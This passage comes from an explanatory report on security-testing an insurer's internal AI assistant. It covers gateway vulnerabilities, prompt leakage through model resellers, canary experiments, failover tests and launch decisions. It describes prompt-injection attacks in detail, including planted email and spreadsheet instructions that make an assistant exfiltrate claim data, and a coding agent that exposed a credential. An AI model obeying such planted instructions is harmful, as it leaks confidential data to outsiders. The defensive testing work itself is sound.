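LiteLLM's two founders, Dholakia and Jaffer, write in *Security Update* that the flaw's practical impact depends on who could reach the gateway, the database's permissions and what it stored. Sysdig saw the first attempt to exploit the flaw 36 hours and 7 minutes after the advisory entered a public database. According to Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-42208*, the attacker already knew the layout of LiteLLM's database and targeted three tables, which held the gateway's own user keys, the vendors' keys and the configuration. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency,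 CISA, added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 8 May.

The second flaw let any user of the gateway run commands on its server. LiteLLM had two endpoints for testing a connection to a tool server, and each would start whatever program the request named. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* quotes the developers' admission that the endpoints checked for a valid key but not for the user's role. The security firm Horizon3.ai combined this flaw with one in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM uses, to run commands without a key (The Hacker News, 2026). The repaired endpoints accept requests only from administrators.

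An intruder with the vendors' keys can run up charges and read any files Brackwater has stored under those keys. An intruder who can also edit the gateway's configuration could replace vendor B's address with their own server's and forward each request to B. Ines would still get normal answers, but the intruder could read every prompt sent to B.

Updating the gateway closes the flaw, but Brackwater would still have to cancel any copied keys at each vendor and issue new ones. It could also limit the damage in advance by running a small separate gateway for medical claims that holds only B's key. That gateway couldn't send a report to C even if a developer got the failover rule wrong, because C would refuse a request without a valid key. Brackwater would, however, have to maintain a second system.

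### An approved vendor, but somebody else's account

Firewalls usually allow or block traffic by destination. A rule that lets Brackwater's servers contact vendor B lets them reach any account at B, including one opened by an attacker. The key in the request determines which account receives the data, and an ordinary firewall can't read it.

The attack on Claude Cowork used this gap. At Brackwater, the contractor's email might include a key to B's file storage and instructions for the assistant's code-running tool to use it to send a claims file there. The network log would show normal traffic to an approved vendor, and the contractor could sign in to B and download the file.

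Brackwater can close this route by allowing only the gateway to contact the vendors. A tool that runs code then cannot connect directly to B, even if the email tells it to. The gateway should also discard any key in a request and insert Brackwater's own.

### Copies that stay behind

Many vendors let a customer upload a file once and refer to it in later requests, or build a search index from a collection of files. When Ines deletes a chat, the platform deletes its own record of the conversation, but the uploaded PDF stays at the vendor unless Brackwater's developers also wrote code to delete it there. A pilot project may have left an index in the company's account with a vendor it stopped using last year.

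An intermediary can leak files even if every model vendor is careful. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that 302.ai, which resells access to the leading models, left a storage container open to the public. The container held 22.72 terabytes of data, including more than 144,000 chat logs, some of them from a manufacturer's customer support chatbot. The manufacturer's customers had probably never heard of 302.ai. The researchers had no evidence that criminals had downloaded any of the data.

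Tracing services create another set of copies of the prompts. Developers use them to see each step the assistant took, which passages the search returned and why an answer went wrong. A trace is useful because it contains the full prompt, including the contract, the contractor's email and any medical report Ines uploaded. The company that runs the tracing service can receive as much of this data as the model vendor does. An intruder who takes over one developer's tracing account may be able to read every prompt without breaching the gateway or any vendor.

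Some gateways record full prompts. Router, a gateway from the finance software company Ramp, stores inputs, outputs and tool calls by default and keeps them for a year, according to *Router*, its entry in Slack's app directory. Customers can turn recording off, but that doesn't delete what Router has already stored. OpenRouter doesn't offer customers a way to delete their activity logs. Even if Brackwater negotiates zero retention with all three vendors, a gateway company it hadn't thought of as a vendor could still hold a year of its prompts.

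### Resellers and subcontractors

A company that buys model access through an intermediary may not know who runs the model. Some intermediaries admit that they don't know either. Tangle's *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)* explains that operators on its gateway report which provider they use and that Tangle can't verify these reports, so it excludes those operators when a customer asks for zero retention. OpenRouter lets customers declare that their own agreement with a provider includes zero retention, and routes prompts based on that declaration without checking it. Its privacy policy disclaims responsibility for what the models' operators do with customers' inputs.

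A vendor under direct contract may still use subcontractors. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) describes an incident at an analytics firm that OpenAI used on the website where developers manage their API accounts. It affected API users and a small number of ChatGPT users. Website analytics shouldn't require anybody's prompts, but Brackwater would still want to know about a breach that could help criminals identify which of its developers to target.

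### The Dragos experiment

The best public evidence about what happens to prompts beyond the first vendor comes from the security firm Dragos. From July to November 2026, a team led by HD Moore, its chief research officer, sent nearly two million requests containing fake secrets to AI services and watched for attempts to use the secrets.

Each secret appeared in only one request to one provider, so any use of it identified the request it came from. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* says a typical request contained a web address made for that request, a fake login, and a working key to an empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* also lists domain names and links to private code repositories.

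The researchers also had to work out where each request went. They borrowed an idea from traceroute, a program that lists the machines that relay a message across the internet. When a model's host returns an error, each intermediary may wrap it in its own error message, so the nested text can reveal the chain. A request can also include the address of an image, and whichever system fetches the image reveals its own network address. Dragos used these methods to map roughly 2,000 routes. Hundreds of them included a system that the researchers couldn't identify.

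A canary shows which request leaked but not which company on the route leaked it. To find out, Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers, with fresh secrets in each request. Suppose two resellers each offer a model that runs on the same two hosts, which gives four routes. If both resellers' requests to the first host leak and none to the second do, the first host is the likely source. If only one reseller's requests leak, whichever host they go to, that reseller is the likely source. The comparison works only if each route stays the same during the test, so a router that picks the cheapest host for each request can invalidate the results.

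Dragos found signs of a break-in at at least three hosting providers. In the worst case, attackers stole about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October, tried some of them within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests to AWS. The attackers looked for stored files and passwords, tried to switch on AI models at the account owner's expense, and tried to add their own users so they could return. Because the host had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, Moore concluded that someone was copying the traffic where it entered the host's systems. Real customers' requests entered at the same point, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too. According to Under30CEO, none of the three providers knew until Dragos told them.

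Some resellers read customers' prompts without hacking any system. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that several resellers on one marketplace could use its standard logging to view and keep customers' prompts. UA.News says these resellers passed data to people who later tried the test credentials. A marketplace may also send each request to the lowest bidder, and a reseller who profits from the prompts can afford to bid low.

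Between July and October, someone opened the secret links in more than half of the requests that Dragos sent to models from a Chinese developer, which Moore later identified to Reuters as MiniMax. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. One possible explanation for the higher share is that these settings limit which hosts may receive a request, and a larger proportion of the remaining hosts forwarded requests to MiniMax.

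In one case, a link that Dragos had sent through an American provider appeared in a workplace chat 24 days later. Sentinel Assam's *Chinese AI Services Spark Security Concerns Over Confidential Data Access* reports that three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes, which looks more like colleagues following a link than an automatic scan.

### What the companies replied

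MiniMax said its security system had collected web links from messages that reached its models through other service providers, and had automatically opened some of the links to check for threats. It said it had not kept full conversations, had deleted the stored links and stopped the activity, and had found no evidence that anyone had disclosed conversations to outsiders.

This explanation fits the most common pattern, in which a connection in Singapore opened links two to three days after Dragos sent them. Even under this explanation, the system stored part of the prompt when it stored the links, whatever the customer's settings. The explanation doesn't account for how a link got into a workplace chat. Dragos also saw attempts to download private code that only its requests to MiniMax had mentioned. MiniMax's statement didn't address the chat link or the download attempts, and it isn't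 known who made the attempts or whether they obtained any code.

Atlas Cloud said MiniMax's account matched its own findings, since the links were opened only after it had forwarded the prompts. It stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax and told customers who had used three of MiniMax's models to treat any secrets in their prompts as exposed. Atlas Cloud had an interest in blaming a company that handled the prompts after it did, but Moore's comparison supports its account. The pattern appeared only when requests reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran the same models.

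OpenRouter found no evidence of a breach in its own systems. It removed three providers, notified customers who might be affected, and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints until they pass a check. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says nobody has named the three, but ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, which cites OpenRouter's statement, names them as Together AI, Phala and Novita and gives each one's explanation.

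| Provider | Its explanation | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and a stranger used it to download stored samples of prompts | Prompts from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker broke into a server that handled requests for a DeepSeek model | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests to MiniMax's own service | 28 May to 11 November |

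Novita describes misrouting rather than a break-in, so the three providers that OpenRouter removed may not be the three hosts that Dragos believes attackers compromised. The misrouting is also a real example of the failover problem, because customers who had chosen one host got another for more than five months.

### Marketplaces and direct contracts

Brackwater's three vendors have direct contracts, and these results are weak evidence of how often such vendors leak, because Dragos concentrated on routers, resellers and hosts that compete on price. ENTER.CO says that all two million prompts went through OpenRouter, but Reuters describes requests to AI providers more generally. Techno-Science's *Segredos confiados a IAs explorados por desconhecidos* also notes that the study doesn't show that every AI provider leaks conversations.

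Each reseller in a chain is another company that could read the prompts, and the customer usually has a contract with only the first. Cybernews quotes Moore as saying that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". With a direct contract, the company that made the promise also runs the model or chooses who does, and a large vendor has more to lose from breaking its word. Moore therefore recommends running models on one's own machines where possible, and otherwise buying directly from a major provider. The advice is sensible, but it is based on the shorter chain and not on a measured leak rate for direct contracts, which Brackwater can test for itself.

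### Testing the routes

The testers send canaries to every vendor by every route the gateway can use, including those it uses only in an outage. Each request contains a new web address, a fake login and a key to an empty cloud account unconnected to Brackwater's real ones. The testers switch off the assistant's web tools first, because otherwise the model might open the address itself.

Brackwater's own systems could also set off a canary, for example when a security tool scans the logs and follows every address it finds. The testers therefore send some canaries to a dummy vendor, a small program on Brackwater's network that returns fixed text. These canaries pass through the whole platform but never leave the company, so if somebody uses one, the leak is inside Brackwater.

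If the testers send 300 canaries by one route and nobody uses any, they can say with 95% confidence that the share of requests from which someone steals and uses a secret is below about 1%. This assumes that the risk stays the same from day to day, but a break-in can raise it suddenly. Phala dated the start of its intrusion to 21 October, so 300 canaries sent on the 20th would have found nothing. It would be better to send ten a day for a month, and Brackwater should keep sending a few after launch.

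The testers must also keep watching after they stop sending prompts, because strangers opened some of Dragos's links within days and others months later. Even a long period without activity does not rule out someone reading the prompts for their business content, since that person may have no use for a cloud key.

### Forcing a failover

Waiting for vendor B to fail is impractical, so the testers simulate an outage on a copy of the platform. A program placed between the gateway and B can return any error they choose. They then send a fake medical report and see where it goes. Gateways often have separate rules for different errors, so one simulated outage isn't enough.

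| Fault the testers imitate | Why to test it separately |
|---|---|
| B refuses the connection | This is the outage that developers usually have in mind |
| B reports too many requests | It may happen on any busy day after a storm |
| B doesn't answer within a minute | B may have received the report already, so a second attempt leaves copies at two vendors |
| B rejects the request as too long | The gateway may look for any model that accepts longer inputs |
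| B rejects the key | A developer may have set up an emergency key for another vendor |

In each case, the correct result for a medical report is an error message that tells Ines to try again later. A question about the canteen can go to C. The testers then restore the connection to B and continue both conversations, because some gateways keep a conversation with the vendor that answered last.

Testers check the model menu in the same way. A tester gives vendor B's model a canary, switches to vendor C's model, types "hello" and reads the request that the gateway sends. If the request contains the canary, vendor C has received the earlier conversation.

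### Capturing what leaves

The gateway logs only the traffic that passes through it. To find traffic that bypasses it, the testers record all outbound traffic from a copy of the platform. They install a proxy whose certificate the servers trust, so that it can decrypt the traffic, and note each connection's destination, amount of data and account key. They then compare this record with the gateway's log and the list of approved routes.

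An experiment with Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, shows why the amount of data matters. The Hacker News' *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (2026) describes how a researcher who publishes as cereblab put a canary file in a code repository and told the tool not to open it. The model never read the file, but the program uploaded the whole repository to a storage container over a second connection. cereblab captured and unpacked the upload, which contained the canary file and the code's full history.

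With a 12-gigabyte repository, the conversation with the model used about 192 kilobytes, while the second connection carried 5.10 gibibytes, roughly 27,800 times as much. A tester who examined only the prompts would have missed this transfer. Turning off "Improve the model" made no difference to the transfer, because the setting controls only whether xAI may train on the data. The capture doesn't show that anyone at xAI read the code or trained a model on it.

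The uploads stopped on 13 July, although cereblab was still using the same version of the program. xAI had changed a setting on its own servers. A vendor can presumably switch such a feature on in the same way, so a capture before launch shows only how the vendor's software behaved that week. Brackwater should repeat the capture periodically and watch for sudden changes in volume between captures.

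The traffic record also helps testers check whether data can leave through an outsider's account at an approved vendor. The testers open their own account at vendor B and plant an email that tells the assistant to upload a canary file there using the testers' key. If the file arrives in their account, the firewall's list of approved vendors did not protect against this attack. If the gateway replaces the testers' key with Brackwater's, the file may end up in Brackwater's own account at B, which is much less serious but still worth reporting.

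### Keys and deletion

The testers list what each vendor key should be able to do and then try everything else. A key for asking the model questions shouldn't be able to list stored files, create new keys or change retention settings. The testers put a canary file in one of Brackwater's projects at the vendor and try to read it with another project's key. They also try the production key from a computer outside the company's network, since some vendors let a customer restrict where a key works.

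Staff keys for the gateway need the same testing. The testers use Ines's key to call each administrative endpoint, including those that only test a setting or preview a connection. LiteLLM's developers had protected the endpoint for saving a tool server but not the two for testing one.

To check deletion, a tester uploads a canary file through the chat window, asks a question about it and confirms that it appears everywhere it should, such as the vendor's file storage, the search index and the tracing service. The tester then deletes the chat as Ines would and checks those places again. The tester repeats this for an employee who leaves the company and for a vendor whose contract ends.

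Brackwater can query B's file service to check whether the PDF still exists, but it can't search B's backups or abuse-monitoring records for other copies. The report should state that the file disappeared from the places the testers could search, and list the places they couldn't.

### What needs the vendor's consent

Brackwater can test its own gateway, settings and keys, and can normally put fake secrets in its own prompts, although the testers should read each vendor's terms first. Without B's consent, they may not look for flaws in B's servers, try to read other customers' data, flood B with traffic or trick B's staff into revealing information. B's consent doesn't cover the cloud company whose machines B rents. If a Brackwater key unexpectedly opens someone else's file, the tester should stop, keep only enough evidence to show the fault and tell B.

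Brackwater has to rely on evidence from others for everything behind that line. An independent audit or a summary of B's own penetration test shows that someone examined B's systems, but Brackwater needs to check the dates and whether the work covered the service it actually buys. A contract can require B to name its subcontractors, obtain approval for new ones and report breaches quickly. This gives Brackwater a remedy if someone discovers that B has broken those terms.

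Technical limits on what a vendor can read are stronger evidence of isolation than a promise not to look. OpenAI is developing an option to store customers' content encrypted with keys that only the customer controls, so its staff can't read the stored copy. The model still has to process readable text, so Brackwater should ask who could see that text during processing.

Vendors' own canary results would also help. OpenRouter has adopted Dragos's method to check where its providers forward requests, and Brackwater can ask A, B and C whether they do anything similar with their subcontractors. If C can offer only a sentence in its terms of service, Brackwater has a good reason to keep customer data away from C and to make sure the failover rule doesn't send it there.

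## How an assessment is scoped, run and reported

Brackwater's testers have to fit all these checks into the weeks before launch. If the launch is eight weeks away and Brackwater has hired two testers for three weeks, they have 30 tester-days. The developers then need about two weeks for repairs, and the testers return for three days to check the fixes.

### Scope and written permission

The scope includes the sign-in service, the chat window, every endpoint on the application server, the document index, the logs, the gateway with its vendor keys, and the email tool. It also includes the development copy, because nobody has yet checked what it shares with production. The vendors' own servers are excluded unless the vendors consent. The assessment also excludes Tom's free chatbot, which Brackwater's security team will deal with separately, and tests for biased or offensive answers. SRLabs,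 for example, turns down work that is mainly about such answers.

As well as listing systems, the scope should give testers goals, such as reading another employee's conversation, getting a claim number to an outside address or making the gateway send a medical report to vendor C. With only a list, testers could check every system without combining weaknesses. AppSec Labs' *AI and LLM Penetration Testing* describes a similar approach, in which testers chain findings to show real damage instead of reporting "an interesting prompt".

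Someone with authority over all these systems signs a letter of permission. It lists the testers, their accounts, the network addresses they will use, the dates, the permitted and prohibited techniques, and a phone number that is answered at night. Without the letter, a tester who opens a colleague's conversation may be breaking the law. On an AI platform, the letter should also allow testers to plant false instructions in emails and documents and to send fake secrets to vendors. Brackwater should set a spending limit with each vendor because SRLabs sometimes tries to run up the client's model bill by triggering endless reasoning.

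### Access and test data

With two testers, Brackwater can use different levels of access at the same time. One tester spends two days as an outsider who knows only the company's name, while the other reads the documentation, code and configuration. They compare notes on the third day. The outsider's failures don't prove much, since a real attacker may have months, but anything found in two days needs urgent repair. Both testers then get two employee accounts for each role and consult the code as they test.

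The testers do most of their work on a copy of the platform that has production's settings but contains invented claims and canaries, so that a successful attack exposes no customer data. Because the copy may still differ from production in some setting that matters, they compare the two configurations and repeat a few harmless checks on production, such as whether each endpoint rejects a request without a token.

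### Stop conditions and daily contact

The testers stop and phone Brackwater if they see a real customer's data, find traces of another intruder, slow the service for staff or send a message to a real outsider. They also phone on the same day about any flaw that a stranger could use immediately, such as the development copy being open to the internet, rather than leave it for the written report three weeks later.

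Otherwise, a fifteen-minute call each morning is enough. The testers say what they tried and what they plan to try next, and the developers say what they have changed. These updates matter more than they would for ordinary software. If a developer rewrites the system prompt on Wednesday, the testers can't combine Tuesday's injection results with Thursday's, because they tested two different platforms. Brackwater should freeze the prompts, models and tools during the injection tests if it can.

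One member of the security team knows the schedule and the others don't. The testers can then record which attacks set off an alarm.

### Days and order of work

No published study shows the best way to divide the days, so the following is a judgement for a platform like Brackwater's.

| Work | Tester-days |
|---|---|
| Mapping, including the two days as a stranger | 4 |
| Application flaws, identities and permissions | 8 |
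| Sessions | 6 |
| Prompt injection | 6 |
| Vendors | 3 |
| Report and handover | 3 |

Mapping, application flaws and sessions take 18 of the 27 testing days. AppSec Labs' catalogue for AI applications has a similar balance, with 52 ordinary test cases and 26 for the model and what surrounds it. The number of test cases is only a rough guide to testing time, but it suggests that a test made up mostly of prompts would leave out a lot.

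The vendor tests take the fewest days of work but start first, because the canaries need weeks to produce a result. On the first morning, the testers set up a script that sends ten canaries a day and leave it running until the launch decision.

For everything else, SRLabs' order makes sense: exposure and configuration, then identity and privilege, then the application around the model, and finally the model itself. An attacker meets them in the same order. Testers also can't choose a realistic goal for an injection until they know what the email tool's credentials can open. Developers tend to take longer to fix permissions than to change a setting, so it helps to find permission faults in the first week.

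SRLabs makes an exception for assistants with tools and memory, starting with two other checks. It compares what the model is told about each tool with what the tool actually does, since a tool can return correct results while secretly forwarding data. It also looks for anything written in one session that can influence a later one.

Six days should be enough for prompt injection, even though OWASP ranks it as the greatest risk to applications of this kind, because scripts can repeat the attempts overnight while the testers spend their days inventing new attacks. If the assistant could pay claims, a few days should move from session testing to injection. In any case, the testers should reserve the six days for injection, because ordinary flaws can otherwise take up all the testing time if the first week goes badly.

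### What published guidance tells a tester to do

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* is a set of named tests, including tests for runtime exfiltration, embedding manipulation and supply chain tampering. Srivastava writes in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* that version 1.0 came out in November 2025 and covers the application, model, data and infrastructure. The guide also tests for hallucination, toxic output and content bias, which Brackwater would leave out of this assessment. Its exfiltration and supply chain tests are the closest it has to tests of session leakage and vendor isolation, but a tester would still have to design the two-account test and the simulated outage.

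OWASP's Top 10 lists are shorter. OWASP (2026) published the latest one for language model applications on 3 August. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, it begins with prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (a system being able to do more than it should). None of its ten categories is specifically about keeping users' sessions apart or controlling which vendor receives a prompt. Session leakage would fall under information disclosure, and some vendor problems under supply chain risks. AppSec Labs uses the list as "a checklist rather than a methodology", which seems right.

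The ranking is also a poor guide to how often each problem occurs. ReversingLabs reports that OWASP this year checked its experts' votes against incident records for the first time. OWASP collected 7,714 records and found enough detail to classify 6,639 of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that prompt injection kept first place although relatively few incidents involved it. The incident records don't show that the experts are right, but they could be, because victims may fail to notice many injections.

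OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agents in December. It covers ten core risks, including tool misuse, access control violations, and manipulation of an agent's memory. The list is useful for Brackwater's email tool and for any memory that lasts between sessions, but it covers vendors in less detail.

MITRE ATLAS catalogues attackers' techniques and case studies, based on real attacks on AI systems. A tester can use it to plan a chain of attacks and to label findings in terms other specialists will recognise. It is less useful for faults like ChatGPT's mixed-up connections, which showed people other users' data without an attack.

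NIST's AI Risk Management Framework tells an organisation to govern, map, measure and manage its risks, and is written more for managers than testers. NIST's AI 100-2 report classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and describes defences. Both help Brackwater write its scope, but neither gives a procedure for testing whether Tom can open Ines's chat. NIST's general 2008 guide to security testing is still more practical for that.

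The most detailed instructions are in the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide to testing before launch from IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator. To test for indirect injection, IMDA advises testers to list the outside sources an application reads, plant instructions in a few harmless-looking documents, and then ask ordinary questions that make the application read those documents. It also recommends using canaries to test for data leakage, and says that prompt tests can't replace penetration testing.

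IMDA says in a footnote that the kit doesn't cover caching or storage, and mentions session isolation as a check that developers still need. Vendor routing isn't among the kit's five risks. IMDA's advice on internal applications could also mislead Brackwater, whose staff don't all have the same rights and whose assistant the contractor can reach by email. In an example about a medical chatbot, IMDA suggests that data leakage and hostile prompts may matter less because only staff use it, though it still recommends simple leakage tests for internal applications.

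The kit's advice on sample sizes also needs care. It suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic, but 50 prompts without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 6%. It also says roughly 10,000 prompts can detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. By the formula for repeated attempts, 10,000 prompts would have only a 63% chance of catching such a failure, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000.

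| Guidance | Best use for Brackwater | Covers thinly |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's AI Testing Guide | Choosing individual tests | Sessions, vendor routing |
| Top 10 for language model applications | Checking for forgotten kinds of risk | Sessions, vendor routing |
| Top 10 for agentic applications | Tools, identities and memory | Vendor routing |
| MITRE ATLAS | Planning and labelling attacks | Accidental session leakage |
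| NIST's AI documents | Responsibilities and vocabulary | Sessions, vendor routing |
| IMDA's starter kit | Steps for injection, thresholds | Sessions, vendor routing |

Brackwater therefore has to write most of its own session and vendor tests. Anyone who relied on the OWASP AI Exchange alone would also miss ordinary flaws, because its testing guide leaves out conventional penetration testing on the grounds that others cover it. Brackwater can base the wording of its tests on OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard, a catalogue in which every requirement is meant to be verifiable.

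### Tests that companies and governments have described

Singapore is also the best place to look for published tests. In 2025 the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA helped launch, matched 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) explains that the pilot tested whole applications, while much existing work tested models.

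AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025) describes a test of a chatbot that resembles Brackwater's platform. The chatbot gave a manufacturer's staff product specifications and help with faults. The testing firm Vulcan tried to extract confidential specifications and the system prompt, in English and Chinese. According to IMDA, safeguards that worked in English could fail in Chinese, and role-play was the most effective attack. The chatbot's ability to search company documents made its answers more relevant but also gave it more information to leak. Vulcan recommended masking sensitive information before indexing it and checking access rights for each document.

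The manufacturer considered data leakage critical even though only its staff used the chatbot. This is another reason to doubt IMDA's medical chatbot example. IMDA's summary gives no success rates, and it describes the chatbot as already deployed, so the test may have taken place after launch. Brackwater can still learn from it. If customers write to the claims department in Polish, some of the planted emails should be in Polish too.

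Vulcan also tested *Jingjai*, an assistant that gives employees insurance information, for data leakage and resistance to hostile prompts in several languages. Another pilot case, AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI chatbot* (2025), concentrated on whether answers were accurate, robust and complete. The tester normally also assesses technical and security risks, but focused on model risks for the pilot. A company could therefore truthfully call that chatbot "independently tested" even if nobody had checked whether one user could open another's chat.

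GPT-Legal, a tool from IMDA and the Singapore Academy of Law that summarises court judgments, had a documented test before launch. The developers compared its summaries with reference versions and asked people to check them for subtle errors. As a result, the released version highlights passages that the judgment only weakly supports and names that don't appear in it. The test covered accuracy rather than security, but it is a good example of a result that changed the product.

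Security tests of this kind are getting more attention. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* brought together more than 80 experts to try to make AI applications leak data. However, these exercises mostly test what prompts can get an assistant to reveal, and cover session leakage and vendor isolation much less.

### A finding, written out

A finding has to let a developer reproduce the problem and a manager understand it. SRLabs reports a flaw only after confirming that an attacker can reach it and showing what they gain. It also lists what it ruled out. An injection finding at Brackwater might look like this.

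| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | An outsider's spreadsheet can make the assistant email confidential claim details |
| Preconditions | The attacker knows the claims mailbox address. An employee asks about that contractor after the nightly job has indexed the attachment. The email tool accepts outside addresses without approval. |
| Steps | The attacker emails a spreadsheet with instructions in a cell comment. The employee asks an ordinary question, the search returns the comment, and the model looks up a claim and emails its number to the attacker. |
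| Evidence | Twelve planted claim numbers in the testers' mailbox, with the matching searches, model inputs and tool calls |
| Success rate | Vendor B's model: 12 of 150 attempts (8%), all from 4 of 30 wordings. Vendor A's model: 0 of 150. The best wording worked in 27 of 50 further attempts (54%). |
| Effect | A stranger could obtain details of claims that the employee may open. The testers took only invented claim numbers. |
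| Severity | High |
| Owner | The lead developer of the email tool |
| Repair | The server refuses outside recipients unless the employee has approved the address and the full text. It also removes outside images. |
| Retest criterion | The server refuses every direct call to the tool without approval. No claim number leaves in 300 new attempts, which include the four successful wordings and at least 30 new ones. Staff can still email their managers. |

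The 8% average makes the attack look weaker than it is. The best wording succeeded in 54% of new attempts, so an attacker who finds it needs only about two emails to succeed. The testers measured that rate on new attempts because they had picked the wording for its early success, some of which could have been luck.

The fix is a program on the server that checks the recipient, so the most important part of the retest has a definite answer. Adding a line to the system prompt would have been quicker, but the testers could then have shown only that the attack succeeded less often.

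### Why severity scores fit badly

Most companies rank security flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. It suits flaws that behave the same way every time. For example, a request for a specific conversation either opens it or doesn't, and a developer who repeats the request gets the same result as the tester. CVSS can record that an attack needs special conditions, but it has no field for how often the attack succeeds, such as in 8% of attempts.

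At that rate, a developer who receives the finding and tries the attack three times has a 78% chance of seeing it fail every time, and may close the ticket as impossible to reproduce. The rate can also change when vendor B updates its model, even if nobody at Brackwater has changed the code.

OWASP has proposed an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, AIVSS, for agents. It starts from the CVSS score and adds part of the remaining distance to 10. The size of that part depends on ten features of the agent, such as whether it acts without approval, how powerful its tools are and whether it remembers earlier sessions. Each feature scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The formula is:

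AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (sum of features ÷ 10) × threat) × mitigation

The threat value is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation value runs from 1 for weak defences to 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose the testers give the spreadsheet finding a CVSS score of 6.0. Brackwater's assistant gets 1 for acting without approval, 1 for letting ordinary language control its tools, 0.5 for each of five other features and 0 for the remaining three, for a total of 4.5. This adds 4 × 0.45 × 0.97, or about 1.7, to the CVSS score, giving 7.7, which counts as high. If the testers decide that Brackwater has partial defences, they multiply that result by 0.83 and get 6.4, which counts as medium.

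OWASP's formula has no input for the measured 8% probability, although OWASP says that assessors of AI agents need to think about probability. One of the ten features is unpredictability, but it raises the score. If the assistant were perfectly predictable and the attack worked every time, the score would fall slightly, to 7.6.

AIVSS is more useful for showing what to fix. In OWASP's example, manipulation of an agent's goals scores 2.1 on CVSS but 7.1 on AIVSS because of what the agent can do. OWASP concludes that in such cases developers should restrict the agent's tools, memory or freedom to act, since patching the original flaw would barely reduce the risk. It also warns against averaging scores or treating 9.7 as worse than 9.4. The system is still at version 0.8, and OWASP calls the lowest mitigation value provisional.

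OWASP is also working on a version of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses a series of questions to reach a decision instead of a number. Brackwater could start with its own questions about what it loses if the attack works once and how many times an attacker can try before somebody notices. One success with the spreadsheet gives a stranger a confidential claim. With 20 unnoticed emails, the attacker has an 81% chance of success even at the average rate. If the security team blocked the sender after two emails, the best wording would still have a 79% chance, so Brackwater has to change the tool and can't rely on better monitoring alone.

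### The launch decision

Brackwater should decide before the test which results will stop the launch, because after months of work any failure can start to look acceptable. IMDA recommends this and uses the term "hard gates" for failures so serious that even a low rate is unacceptable. For other failures, a company can set a pass mark. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, sets the pass mark at 95% safe responses by default, though a single failure in a high-stakes case still requires investigation.

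A 95% pass mark makes no sense for access to other people's conversations. Brackwater's hard gates might be that no stranger can read or change anything, no employee can open another's private data, no medical report reaches an unapproved vendor, and no outside text can make the assistant send data out of the company. The testers can't prove that these gates always hold, but one confirmed violation stops the launch until Brackwater removes the cause.

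Removing the cause doesn't always mean repairing the code. Switching a feature off is often quicker.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| An endpoint opens any conversation | Delay the launch until the developers repair it and the testers confirm the repair |
| The spreadsheet attack | Launch without the email tool, once the testers confirm that no other route out works |
| An outage sends medical reports to vendor C | Remove C's key from the gateway and accept that the assistant may be unavailable |
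| A cached answer reaches the wrong employee | Switch off the answer cache and pay the higher model bill |
| Staff can extract the system prompt | Launch, after checking that it contains no secrets |
| Staff can detect that a colleague sent a document they already have | Launch, with a date for separating the caches |

The testers have to check each of these changes as they would a repair. A developer might hide the email button but leave the tool available to the model, or switch off the cache without deleting the answers already in it.

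IMDA allows companies to relax a threshold after testing if they can justify it, for instance because another safeguard limits the damage. That is reasonable, but nobody whose bonus depends on the launch date should be the one arguing for it.

The part of the business that benefits from the platform owns the remaining risk. OWASP suggests a committee that classifies each AI system as high, moderate or low risk, and a senior board, including security, legal and privacy officers, for the most serious decisions. An insurer with 5,000 staff probably has a risk committee that can do this. The testers explain what they found, and the head of security recommends a decision. The head of claims then signs for the risks that remain in the claims assistant, because the claims department must answer to customers if their data leaks.

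The signed record should describe each risk in ordinary language, name the person who will deal with it and give the date the acceptance expires. The head of claims would learn very little from "Medium, 6.4", so it would be better to write that an employee who already has a copy of a confidential memo may be able to tell that a colleague recently gave it to the assistant, and that the developers will fix this by the end of June.

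The testers also have to clean up before they leave. Brackwater closes their accounts and changes any passwords or keys they saw. The testers give Brackwater a list of every email, document and memory note they planted, and someone deletes them from the mailbox, the search index and the assistant's memory. Otherwise Ines could ask the assistant about a contractor six months later and set off one of the test attacks.

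## What a clean test report does and does not show

Suppose Brackwater's testers finish, the developers make their repairs, and the final report lists no serious findings. The head of claims may take this to mean that the platform is safe to launch. That conclusion follows only if five premises are true:

1. The test covered the attack surface.
2. The testers were as capable as the attackers.
3. A real weakness would have shown in the trials they ran.
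4. The platform that Brackwater launches is the one they tested.
5. The developers have repaired what the testers found.

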